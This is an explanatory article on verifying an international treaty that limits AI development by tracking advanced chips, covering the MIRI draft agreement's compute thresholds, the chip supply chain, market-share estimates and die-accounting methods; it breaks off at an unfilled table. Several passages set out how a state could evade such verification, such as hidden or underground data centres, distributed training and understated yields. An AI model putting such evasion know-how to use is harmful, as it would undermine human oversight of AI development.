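# Verifying an AI development treaty by tracking advanced chips

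## Why a treaty on AI development would count chips

Chip tracking is a proposed way to check whether states are complying with an international agreement that limits the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Training the most capable AI systems takes thousands of specialised processors, which a few companies design and a few factories make. An inspectorate that knew how many of these AI chips exist, and where they are, could notice if a party had gathered enough of them for a large secret project. No such treaty is in force as of October 2026. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published a detailed example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), called "the MIRI draft agreement" here. MIRI is a research organisation that expects catastrophe if anyone uses present methods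 to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every cognitive task.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification as the processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. A treaty on AI development would need verification because a state might see a large advantage in secretly continuing while its rivals stopped. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that when verification is weak, even parties that would rather comply may break the rules first because they expect others to.

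### Training, inference and the units

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is the search for good values of those weights. The computer runs the model on a batch of examples, measures the error, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. Developers start with pre-training on a large general dataset, then adapt the model to particular tasks or behaviour in post-training. Inference is the use of the finished model. When a person types a question, the computer passes it through the weights, which no longer change, to produce an answer.

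Both activities consist of arithmetic. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and the total FLOP of a training run measures its size. FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. The H100, a data-centre chip from the American designer NVIDIA, performs about 990 trillion FLOP a second when it stores each number in 16 bits. Since chips differ in speed, people who write about AI policy convert them into H100-equivalents, so that a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The conversion leaves out memory and other features that affect training, but Scher and colleagues use it anyway because they think speed matters most.

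At its full rated speed, one H100 would need about 32 years to perform 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros), so developers run many chips in parallel. About 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. It takes roughly 2,600 H100s running at half their rated speed to finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Shavit (2023) calculated in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that ten H100s could have trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in a year. A projected run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 4,000 H100s for a year, and one of 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP would occupy about 412,000.

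The chips also have to work closely together. A large model's weights do not fit in the memory of a single chip, so developers split them across many chips, which exchange results after every update. That is why large training runs have mostly happened on specialised chips with fast links between them, and why even many gaming computers are a poor substitute.

### What makes chips the thing to check

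Scher and colleagues say they would prefer a treaty that limits dangerous capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. The available proxy for capabilities is the amount of computation, which is done on chips.

The other two ingredients of AI progress, data and algorithms, are hard to inspect, and Baker judges both harder to track than chips. Datasets and training methods are information, which an engineer can copy in minutes and carry across a border on a drive. Shavit points out that once a forbidden training run has produced a model, people can also copy its weights undetectably and run it on consumer hardware. By then, it is mostly too late for a treaty to work. An H100 chip, by contrast, can be in only one place at a time. Sixteen of them cost around $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each, and they need substantial power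 and cooling and carry serial numbers.

Arms control has relied on things that inspectors can measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts physical measurements, which trained experts can validate independently against objective standards, with AI systems, for which no comparable test detects a harmful outcome in advance. Chips can be physically counted, and the count gives an upper limit on how much computing a party can do, but it doesn't show whether any particular model is dangerous.

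The nuclear record suggests that such a system would be better at tracking declared chips than at finding hidden ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, keeps accounts of the nuclear material that states declare. According to Baker, no state has tried to divert a significant quantity from a facility under the agency's standard safeguards, which date from the early 1970s. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities under those safeguards without the inspectors noticing. After the discovery of Iraq's programme in 1991, states gave the agency wider powers to look for undeclared sites. Uranium centrifuges scatter particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, while a hidden chip leaves no such trace. However, far fewer places can make an advanced chip than can mine or process uranium, so a verifier has a better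 chance of counting every chip where it is made.

Scher and Thiergart recommend watching both chips and data centres but relying mainly on chips. Data centres can be hard to find. Satellites can pick up their cooling equipment and waste heat, and a big facility draws a conspicuous amount of electricity, but *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists several countermeasures: building underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water, or putting the data centre inside a power plant. Smaller sites are harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Scher and Thiergart add that developers are getting better at distributed training, in which many separate sites act as one, so a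 cheater might never need a large building.

Chip tracking is useful only as long as dangerous AI requires a lot of chips, and that could change. Shavit noted that researchers disagreed about whether large-scale training would remain important. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. They also worry about systems that improve by computing for longer at inference time, which a cap on training would not limit. Their draft therefore restricts some AI research as well as training, which is much more contentious than requiring an inventory of hardware.

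### From chip logs to a draft treaty

Chip tracking began as a supporting part of a more ambitious scheme. In the design that Shavit published in March 2023, the chips would produce the main evidence. Firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in the chip's memory. Developers would keep a record of every training run, and inspectors would check the fingerprints from a random sample of chips against those records. A directory would record who owned each chip, starting at the factory, so that nobody could keep chips out of the sample.

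Baker, working on the same problem at the same time, asked whether states would accept this kind of verification. His answer was a qualified yes. He argued that two preparations would reduce the foreseeable difficulties to a level that nuclear negotiators had already handled. Engineers would have to develop affordable ways to inspect hardware without exposing its owner's secrets. Governments would have to set up a limited early system that they could expand when the political will appeared, just as the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones.

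Work on the hardware then progressed slowly, and later authors relied more on methods that do not depend on it. Wasil and colleagues sorted ten methods by whose cooperation each one needs. A state can study satellite images, customs data and financial records on its own, or encourage insiders to come forward. Inspections require the suspected state's consent, and automatic location tracking requires rules for chip makers. The group warned that some of the hardware methods needed more research and had no record of real-world use. A few months later, Scher and Thiergart treated locating chips as a policy goal in its own right. They stressed that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready, since inspectors can already visit sites, count chips and install cameras. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues started from an IAEA framework,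 checked their findings in 18 expert interviews and arranged the more promising methods into six layers.

The MIRI draft agreement takes this shift furthest. It would have states gather their chips into declared facilities and give inspectors continuing physical access, because Scher and colleagues saw no significant recent progress on secure on-chip mechanisms and expect them to need another two to five years of development. The directory, which previously supported the chip logs, becomes the base of the system.

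They also say that the political will to adopt such an agreement does not exist. In their view, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence as of mid-2025 to accept a halt. MIRI replies that many policies lack political will until support suddenly appears, and sketches a gradual route on which both countries begin by tracking AI hardware at home. This is a hope about how politics might change, and the technical case for counting chips has no bearing on it.

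### The thresholds, and the arithmetic behind them

Scher and colleagues set limits on the total FLOP of a training run and on the computing capacity that anyone may hold outside monitored facilities. The training limits, and the time 16 H100s would take to reach them, are as follows.

| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft agreement | Time on 16 H100s (8-bit, 50% utilisation) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to 7.3 days |
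| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring | 7.3 days to 2 years |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited | More than 73 days |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | More than 2 years |

A set of chips with a total capacity above 16 H100-equivalents is a "covered chip cluster", which its owner must keep in a declared and monitored facility. Chips count as one set if they share a location, have links between machines faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on the same task. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would qualify.

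The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. An H100 can perform roughly 1,980 trillion FLOP a second on 8-bit numbers, about twice its rate on 16-bit ones. Sixteen of them can perform 3.17 × 10^16 FLOP a second, but real training runs lose much of that to waiting and communication. At 50% utilisation, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, the rate is 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP a second, so a run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 7.3 days and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 730 days. Both times double with 16-bit numbers. Switching to 8-bit numbers does not lower a run's counted FLOP, because the draft counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

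Someone with the largest cluster that may stay undeclared could pass the monitoring threshold in just over a week, but would need two years of continuous running to reach the prohibited level. Scher and colleagues call the longer run "somewhat impractical", which seems fair for a single cluster. The margin is smaller for post-training. Their 10^23 limit is aimed at older models, many of which anyone can already download, and 16 chips would reach it in 73 days. The margins would also shrink if algorithms keep improving. If they became three times as efficient each year, a run that needs 16 chips today would need about five after one year and fewer than two after two years.

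A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. Few individuals own more than 16 H100s, so the present limit would not affect most hobbyists. MIRI compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. The drafters already expect clusters this small to be hard to find, and they mention eight H100s as a possible later limit.

The training limits are strict by current standards. GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, would need approval. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that used about 3 × 10^24, would be illegal to train. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were above the prohibited level. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low as a buffer against better algorithms. They point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits required the signatories to scrap dozens of warships. They describe their numbers as best guesses.

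### How many, where, and doing what

A verifier of these rules has to find out how many AI chips exist, where they are, and what they are computing. Each question requires different evidence, and a verifier can answer one well and another badly.

The total number of chips comes from the factories that make them and, for older stock, from sales records and searches. An error in this total affects the rest of the verification, because inspectors who draw a random sample from a register will never draw a chip that it omits. Scher and colleagues stress that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's stock. Ten thousand missing chips can train the same model whether the world has one million chips or one hundred million.

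Records of chip locations need constant updating, because owners sell, move and scrap chips. Inspectors can count chips on site, or trusted servers can send signals to chips and use the replies to estimate roughly where they are. Scher and Thiergart note that the remote method fails if someone extracts the secret key used to prove a chip's identity, since another device could then answer in its place.

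Even a perfect register of chip locations would not show what the chips are doing. Shavit observes that harmful and beneficial training use the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. By the figures above, a declared hall of 10,000 H100s, all in their proper racks, could cross the 10^24 FLOP line in about 28 hours.

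## The companies and factories a treaty would watch

A count of AI chips has to begin with the companies that design and make them, and a single chip passes through several companies. One example is NVIDIA's B300, which began shipping in mid-2025 and made up just over half of the AI chips NVIDIA sold in the third quarter of that year, according to estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI. One B300 equals about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so seven in one room would exceed the MIRI draft agreement's limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

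### From the design to the data centre

NVIDIA designs chips but owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, meaning a company that runs factories ("fabs") for outside designers. At this step a verifier would want NVIDIA's purchase orders and inventory records. NVIDIA already publishes a rough breakdown of its inventory, which was worth $21.4 billion in January 2026, into raw materials, half-finished chips and finished goods. Finished chips can stay in inventory for a long time, and a count of sales would miss them. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that NVIDIA held roughly 700,000 H200 chips at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers whose purchases still needed approval.

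A company's published accounts are a poor substitute for its internal records. Epoch AI divided NVIDIA's revenue by estimated prices and calculated that the company had shipped 2.54 million chips of the Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, by October 2025. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, put the number at three million. The gap is about 460,000 chips, or more than a million H100-equivalents, even though Epoch trusts NVIDIA's figures more than any other designer's. An error of 15% is acceptable for market research, but verifying a treaty in which 10,000 missing chips matter requires the company's internal records.

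TSMC prints the design, layer by layer, onto silicon wafers 12 inches across. Each wafer yields dozens of usable dies, the rectangles of circuitry that become processors. A B300 contains two dies, made with a process from TSMC's "5-nanometre" family. These manufacturing processes are called nodes. The number in a node's name no longer corresponds to any one measurement, but a lower number means a newer process that fits more circuitry into the same area. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints patterns with light of very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines.

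TSMC has to know how many wafers it finished for each customer, because it bills for them, but it publishes only its revenue from each node. Epoch converts that revenue into wafers using estimated prices. Its 2025 results for the 3-nanometre node were 4% to 13% higher than those of SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm. A verifier could also use ASML's delivery records to list every site that has received an EUV machine.

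The memory comes from other companies, mainly SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. They make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. A B300 carries eight stacks with 288 gigabytes in total, about twice as much as an H200. These companies sell HBM to chip designers by the stack, so inspectors can compare their sales records with the number of processors. If a designer buys enough memory for a million chips and declares 900,000, an inspector has reason to ask about the difference.

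The comparison works less well when buyers stockpile. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Samsung shipped seven million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new US export controls closed off that market. Treaty negotiations would give buyers much more time to stockpile.

TSMC then joins the dies and the memory in a step called advanced packaging. Its version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places them on a thin layer of silicon that carries the dense wiring between them. DonanımHaber's *TSMC talebe yetişemiyor*, a Turkish report from July 2026, counts five TSMC sites for advanced packaging and testing, all in Taiwan. TSMC also makes advanced wafers in Arizona, but it has to fly them to Taiwan for packaging, according to TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS*. A packaging plant has to log the dies and memory that arrive and the packages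 that leave, including the failures, so it is probably the most informative single place on the route.

Testing comes before and after packaging, and it has become slow enough to limit output. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, Blackwell chips take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, could take up to seven times as long. Someone who wanted to divert working chips at this stage would need hours on scarce equipment, and the test logs would record that use. Epoch assumes that TSMC completes the processor wafers about ten weeks before the finished chip ships and that packaging begins about eight weeks before shipment, so an inspector who compares wafers with shipments has to allow for the delay.

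After testing, the chips are built into servers. NVIDIA sells some complete servers, but Dell, Supermicro and the large cloud companies assemble most of them. Blackwell chips usually come in racks of 72. Each rack sells for around $3 million and has roughly the computing power of 180 H100s. The assemblers have parts lists and delivery addresses, and they are the last companies to handle the chips before the owner. Most racks go to a few buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

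TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, told investors in October 2026 that the company had sent teams to the United States to see how far the cloud companies had got with building data centres and securing electricity, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*. TSMC wanted to know whether the demand for chips was real. A treaty inspectorate would make much the same visits to find out whether the chips had arrived.

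### Chips from AMD, Google and Amazon

AMD is NVIDIA's main rival in selling AI chips to other companies. Its chips go through nearly the same supply chain at TSMC, and it publishes similar accounts. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, and different organisations hold the useful records for those chips.

Google decides on the overall architecture of its chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Broadcom, an American chip company, turns that into a physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. A verifier would therefore learn little from Google's accounts about how many TPUs are in production, and would have to go to Broadcom. Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs its Trainium chip with help from the outside design firms Marvell and Alchip. Epoch AI is less sure of its figures for Amazon than for any other designer. Meta and Microsoft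 also have their own chips, but Epoch says they produce far fewer than Google and Amazon.

In-house chips used to be easier for a verifier to track because they went straight from the factory to their designer's own buildings. This is changing for Google's TPUs. According to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models, committed in October 2025 to using up to one million TPUs, and Meta entered talks about a large deployment in February 2026. Once Google's chips have several owners and sites, inspectors will have to follow them much as they follow NVIDIA's.

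### What NVIDIA's share measures

Writers often say that NVIDIA designs nearly all AI chips. If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says "the vast majority" in its notes to a draft treaty. Some of the percentages behind such claims are above 90%, and they measure different things.

The highest estimate of NVIDIA's share is 98%. The research firm TechInsights counted 3.76 million NVIDIA chips among the 3.85 million data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) shipped in 2023, as reported by TheCCPress. This count excludes in-house chips such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, which are not GPUs. It also seems to include many weaker cards, because Epoch's estimates for NVIDIA's main AI chips in 2023 add up to only about 1.3 million. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) gives a figure of 91%, but this is NVIDIA's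 share of the chip citations that the index tracks. It reflects which chips people write about using, so Google's own use of TPUs would barely register.

Epoch's quarterly estimates allow a better comparison. Adding them up by designer gives the following shares.

| Designer | Computing capacity, 2024 | Computing capacity, Jan–Sep 2025 | Number of chips, Jan–Sep 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 63% | 62% | 43% |
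| Google | 14% | 19% | 27% |
| Amazon | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| AMD | 10% | 5% | 4% |
| Huawei | 3% | 4% | 8% |
| Total | 5.3 million H100-equivalents | 9.7 million H100-equivalents | 7.7 million chips |

NVIDIA is by far the largest chip designer, but a scheme that had only its cooperation would have missed more than a third of the new computing capacity in 2025. It would also have missed more than half of the physical chips, because most of Google's and Amazon's chips are slower than NVIDIA's B300, so it takes more of them to provide the same capacity. The number of chips matters because a register has to list each one, whatever its speed.

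These numbers are rough estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that most of its 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. It converts between chips using their rated peak speed on 8-bit numbers rather than measured performance, and it leaves out smaller chip designers.

Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives NVIDIA 2.96 million H100-equivalents for the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5% of the total. Adding that quarter brings the year's output to roughly 14 million H100-equivalents, more than two and a half times the 2024 figure, though the sum is approximate because the two sources differ on Amazon. Output in 2026 is certainly higher. The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's data-centre revenue reached $89 billion in a single quarter. That is about twice its quarterly average between February and October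 2025, but prices and product mix have also changed, so the number of chips may not have doubled.

### What TSMC's 90% measures

The usual figure for TSMC has a similar problem, though this one is probably too low. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, states that TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Epoch traces the 90% to analysts' estimates of TSMC's share of all advanced manufacturing capacity, which also serves phones, personal computers and network equipment. Some of those estimates may include the older 7-nanometre node. For 5 nanometres and below, Epoch uses a range of 85% to 95%.

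TSMC's share of actual AI chips is higher. It makes the processors for all four American designers in the table. Even if it had made none of Huawei's, its share of the capacity sold in the first nine months of 2025 would have been about 96%, or 92% by number of chips.

The difference matters because AI chips were a small part of what advanced fabs made. Epoch AI calculates that the four American designers took about 12% of the world's 3- to 5-nanometre wafers in 2025, or some 400,000 of more than three million. An inspector on the fab floor would mostly see wafers for other products. The notes on If Anyone Builds It argue that AI chips are easy to recognise from their large HBM capacity and their circuits for multiplying matrices. But the wafers don't have the memory attached yet, so the inspector would need access to the die's layout.

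TSMC can also switch production capacity from phone chips to AI chips. SemiAnalysis calculated that moving a quarter of the 3-nanometre phone wafers to AI would yield about 700,000 extra Rubin chips or 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. Verifying a cap on AI chip production would therefore require monitoring wafers meant for other products as well.

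An inspector would have less to sort through at memory and packaging plants, because almost everything in them is for AI. The same four designers took more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (by value) and of its CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025, although another Epoch analysis puts their share of packaging at 80–85% after TSMC expanded capacity.

### Which steps are hardest to duplicate

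Whether a state could build a second, secret supply chain depends on its hardest step. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that no covert fab could currently produce frontier AI chips, because such a fab is too large and complex, and they expect this to hold in the coming years. Their paper, *How to Catch a GPU*, comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with threats to human survival. Koopmanschap and Barten also think that tracking every chip from fabrication to a monitored data centre, backed by controls on fabs, is technically sufficient to keep new chips in view, and that governments could halt production altogether in the worst case. They do not assess the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems of doing so.

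The strongest barrier to new chipmakers is the need for EUV machines, which only one company makes. The barrier is not absolute, since SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's processors, manages without them. Building a working fab is nearly as hard as getting the machines. TSMC has finished the building for its second Arizona fab and is installing the equipment, but it does not expect mass production there before the third quarter of 2027. SemiAnalysis judged in March 2026 that TSMC, which has more money and experience than any newcomer, would need at least two years to catch up with demand. Some of TSMC's equipment now takes eight months to arrive.

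Three companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at scale, and all three have effectively sold out. Epoch expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the EUV machines. ASML makes those machines, so its delivery records would help inspectors find new memory plants as well as new fabs.

Packaging gets the most attention as a bottleneck because it held back AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, but that shortage does not prove that packaging is hard to copy. Packaging capacity has grown quickly compared with fabs, and other firms are already taking TSMC's overflow. TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later, nearly a fivefold increase. Estimates for 2026 run from 106,000 in Tom's Hardware to more than 130,000 in Asianet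 Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs*, and both outlets report plans for at least 200,000 in 2027.

The newest packages are still hard to make. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*, TSMC is mass-producing packages that hold up to 12 memory stacks and cover 5.5 times the largest area a lithography machine can print at once. The claimed yield, or share that work, is above 98%. A secret plant could accept smaller packages and a lower yield. If a determined state already had the wafers and memory, packaging would probably not stop it for long, and server assembly would hardly slow it down.

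The notes on If Anyone Builds It propose monitoring HBM production, die fabrication and every later step, along with EUV machines. They also propose tighter rules for manufacturing equipment than for chips. A chip is useful for a few years, but a country that joined the treaty, built fabs and then withdrew could keep making new chips.

### Whether the number of sites is growing

The table shows in-house chips making up a growing share of capacity, with Google's rising from 14% to 19% in a year. So far NVIDIA's share has held steady, while AMD's has halved. As Google and Amazon grow, an inspectorate has to examine the orders of a few more companies, including Broadcom, Marvell and Alchip. It has no new fabs to watch, because all of these companies use TSMC.

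TSMC is adding plants in Taiwan and abroad. The notes on If Anyone Builds It say that only two or three plants probably support the 5-nanometre node, which most AI chips have used so far. NVIDIA, Google, Amazon and AMD are moving to 3 nanometres in 2026. TSMC plans two more fabs for that node in Tainan, one in the first half of 2027 and one in the first half of 2028, as well as the one in Arizona and another in Japan in 2028. It has nearly 20 new fabs and packaging plants under way, 13 of them in Taiwan. It is also considering a site in Texas, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ*.

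Even if every one of these plants made AI chips, the list of sites would grow by only about twenty. An inspectorate could manage that, although it would need staff and permission in more countries. As the fabs specialise, it may become easier to tell what they are making. SemiAnalysis expects AI to account for 86% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2027, up from just under 60% in 2026.

Packaging is dispersing faster. Intel designs processors and runs its own advanced fabs, but its immediate opportunity in AI is a packaging method called EMIB-T, which connects dies and memory through small silicon bridges instead of a full silicon layer. EMIB-T suits chips that companies such as Google and Amazon design for their own use. Taiwanese analysts cited by TecnoAndroid expect Intel to have capacity equal to 40,000–45,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2028, compared with 260,000 at TSMC by the end of that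 year. Intel would then have about 14% of the two companies' combined capacity.

TSMC plans two packaging plants in Arizona, and GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, has agreed to make the silicon layers for CoWoS in the United States, with production due to ramp up in 2028. ASE, Amkor, Powertech and other assembly and test firms are also getting more orders. Inspectors would therefore have more sites to watch and more shipments to track between them. The shipments are the harder problem, because dies that now stay in TSMC's custody until they are finished chips would travel to other companies as loose parts, which are small and easy to hide.

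Samsung is the other company that could reduce TSMC's dominance in fabrication. It already runs advanced fabs, and Elon Musk announced in July 2025 that it would make Tesla's AI6 chip at a new plant in Texas. Tesla's order alone does not end that dominance, and Wei says that every AI customer currently works with TSMC. But Samsung also makes HBM and offers advanced packaging, so it could in principle produce a complete AI chip without another company handling the dies or the memory. With a B300, inspectors can compare TSMC's figures with the memory supplier's. If Samsung made the whole chip, both sets of figures would come from Samsung, and inspectors would have to rely much more on what they could count inside its plants.

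## Counting chips as they are made

Before inspectors can count AI chips in a factory, they need a rule for recognising them. The MIRI draft agreement covers chips "designed primarily for AI computations" and any other hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI. Scher and colleagues admit that no sharp boundary separates these chips from others, and they leave the exact definition to an annex. For data centres, they avoid the problem by limiting total computing capacity, whatever chips provide it. That approach does not work in a factory, where an inspector has to decide whether to count each chip.

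### Which dies to count

The draft measures computing capacity by total processing performance (TPP), a unit that US export rules also use:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS means trillions of multiply-accumulate operations a second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula includes a 2 because this counts as two operations. The bit length is the number of bits in each number multiplied. An H100 performs 495 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. Its TPP is the same for 8-bit numbers, because it processes them twice as fast but they are half as long. The draft excludes the higher "sparse" speeds that companies advertise for data with many zeros.

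The draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is therefore 253,440 TPP. US law allows much more. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight of a rule from November 2026, gives one of the rule's thresholds as 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than this in remote computing to companies from China and certain other countries.

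An inspector with access to the layout can estimate a die's TPP while it is still part of a wafer, even though nobody can run it at full speed yet. AI chips contain matrix units, circuits that multiply whole grids of numbers at once. To get the MacTOPS, the inspector multiplies the number of units by the operations each performs per clock cycle and by the clock speed. The designer chooses the clock speed and could declare a low one, so a treaty would have to use the highest speed the silicon supports.

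Having matrix units doesn't make a chip an AI chip, because phone and gaming chips have them too. HBM is a better sign, but it is added only after the wafer stage, and some AI chips, such as the first ones from the American company Groq, don't use it. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, distinguishes data-centre chips from gaming chips by their parallel processing, memory bandwidth and AI features, which differ mostly in degree.

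An inspector could tell a wafer of phone processors from a wafer of H100s at a glance, because the dies differ so much in size. A wafer holds about 640 dies of 100 mm², a typical size for a phone processor, but only about 63 dies the size of an H100's. However, AMD already builds AI processors from several small compute dies, and a designer who wanted to avoid inspection could do the same.

Gaming chips are harder to count because the same die can be used in both gaming and data-centre products. NVIDIA put its AD102 die into the GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card, and the L40S, a data-centre card. Inspecting the wafer cannot show which product a die will end up in, so a treaty has to count all such dies or none. Counting all would bring millions of gaming cards into the system.

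### What Article VI would require

Article VI of the draft covers production and assigns the monitoring to a Coalition Technical Body, an inspectorate that answers to an Executive Council initially made up of the United States and China. The inspectorate would track each new AI chip from the production of its dies and memory until its installation in a declared facility.

The article leaves the methods to another annex. Scher and Thiergart suggest inspectors, cameras, employee interviews, inventory audits and a chain of custody, in which companies document every transfer and period of storage. Inspectors would check that a plant has the capacity it claims and isn't making or shipping anything undeclared.

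If the technical body cannot monitor a plant, or has not started to, the plant must stop making AI chips until acceptable measures are in place, so a state that keeps inspectors out loses the plant's output of AI chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes checking shutdowns with satellite images and electricity monitoring, and inspecting working fabs to confirm that they make only authorised designs or stay below a maximum number of chips. Remote monitoring would probably be enough for a fab that closes completely, but a fab that stopped making AI chips and carried on with phone chips would look much the same from outside as it did before.

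The same difficulty affects MIRI's fallback, a ban on all new AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest it in case monitoring or preventing smuggling proves infeasible, but they accept that someone would still have to check that the remaining fabs made only other products. A ban would simplify the inspectors' job, but they would still need access to the fabs.

Article VI also lets the Executive Council cap annual production. The cap would let owners replace ageing chips and expand modestly, while preventing a party from stockpiling chips it could use to race ahead after leaving the agreement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also includes production quotas among the tools for pausing AI training.

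The draft gives no figure, but such a cap would cut production steeply. By the estimates in the previous section, companies sold roughly 19 million H100-equivalents in 2024 and 2025 together. If chips last five years, replacing that stock takes about 4 million a year, less than a third of 2025 output. A cap would also make an exact count more important, since a company could exceed the cap even if every chip went to a declared data centre.

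Most of the relevant fabs are in Taiwan, which could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues point to a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

### A balance sheet for dies

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a chip register to nuclear material accountancy, the bookkeeping that inspectors use to check whether uranium or plutonium has gone missing. For a given period, a nuclear plant works out its "material unaccounted for" (MUF):

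MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Even when nothing has been stolen, a plant's records rarely match its measured stock of nuclear material exactly, because powders and liquids stick to pipes and every measurement has some error. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%. Its records could be off by 80 kg without any theft, which is ten times the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

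Chip inspectors have an easier job in this respect, because wafers and dies are separate objects that they can count exactly. They could draw up a balance for each stage of production.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer processing | Blank wafers | Finished wafers, broken or rejected wafers | Deliveries from the wafer supplier |
| Testing and cutting | Dies on finished wafers | Working dies, rejected dies | Count and retest of the rejects |
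| Packaging | Working dies, HBM stacks | Packaged chips, failed packages | Sales records of the memory makers |
| Final testing and assembly | Packaged chips | Servers, failed chips | Count at the data centre |

Every stage also has stock waiting to move on. With the ten-week delay and the 400,000 wafers a year mentioned earlier, about 77,000 wafers' worth of dies would be between finished wafer and shipped chip at any time. Inspectors would have to count this stock at all the plants on the same day. Otherwise a company could show the same dies to one team on Monday and another on Thursday.

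Yield is the hardest figure to verify. If a fab makes 100 dies and declares 60 good ones and 40 rejects, the total is correct even if 65 of them work, so counting the dies will not reveal that the company understated its yield.

### How much a false yield could hide

The H100's die has an area of 814 mm², and fabs make it on round wafers 300 mm across. The standard approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer is

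N ≈ πd² / 4S − πd / √(2S)

where *d* is the diameter of the wafer and *S* is the area of the die. Dividing the wafer's area by the die's gives 86.8. The formula then subtracts 23.4 for the incomplete dies around the edge, which leaves about 63. Inspectors would not need to rely on the approximation, because they could count the dies on one wafer and every other wafer of that design would have the same number.

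Ten thousand wafers carry 630,000 dies. Suppose that 70% of them work and that the company declares a yield of 65%.

| | Actual | Declared |
|---|---|---|
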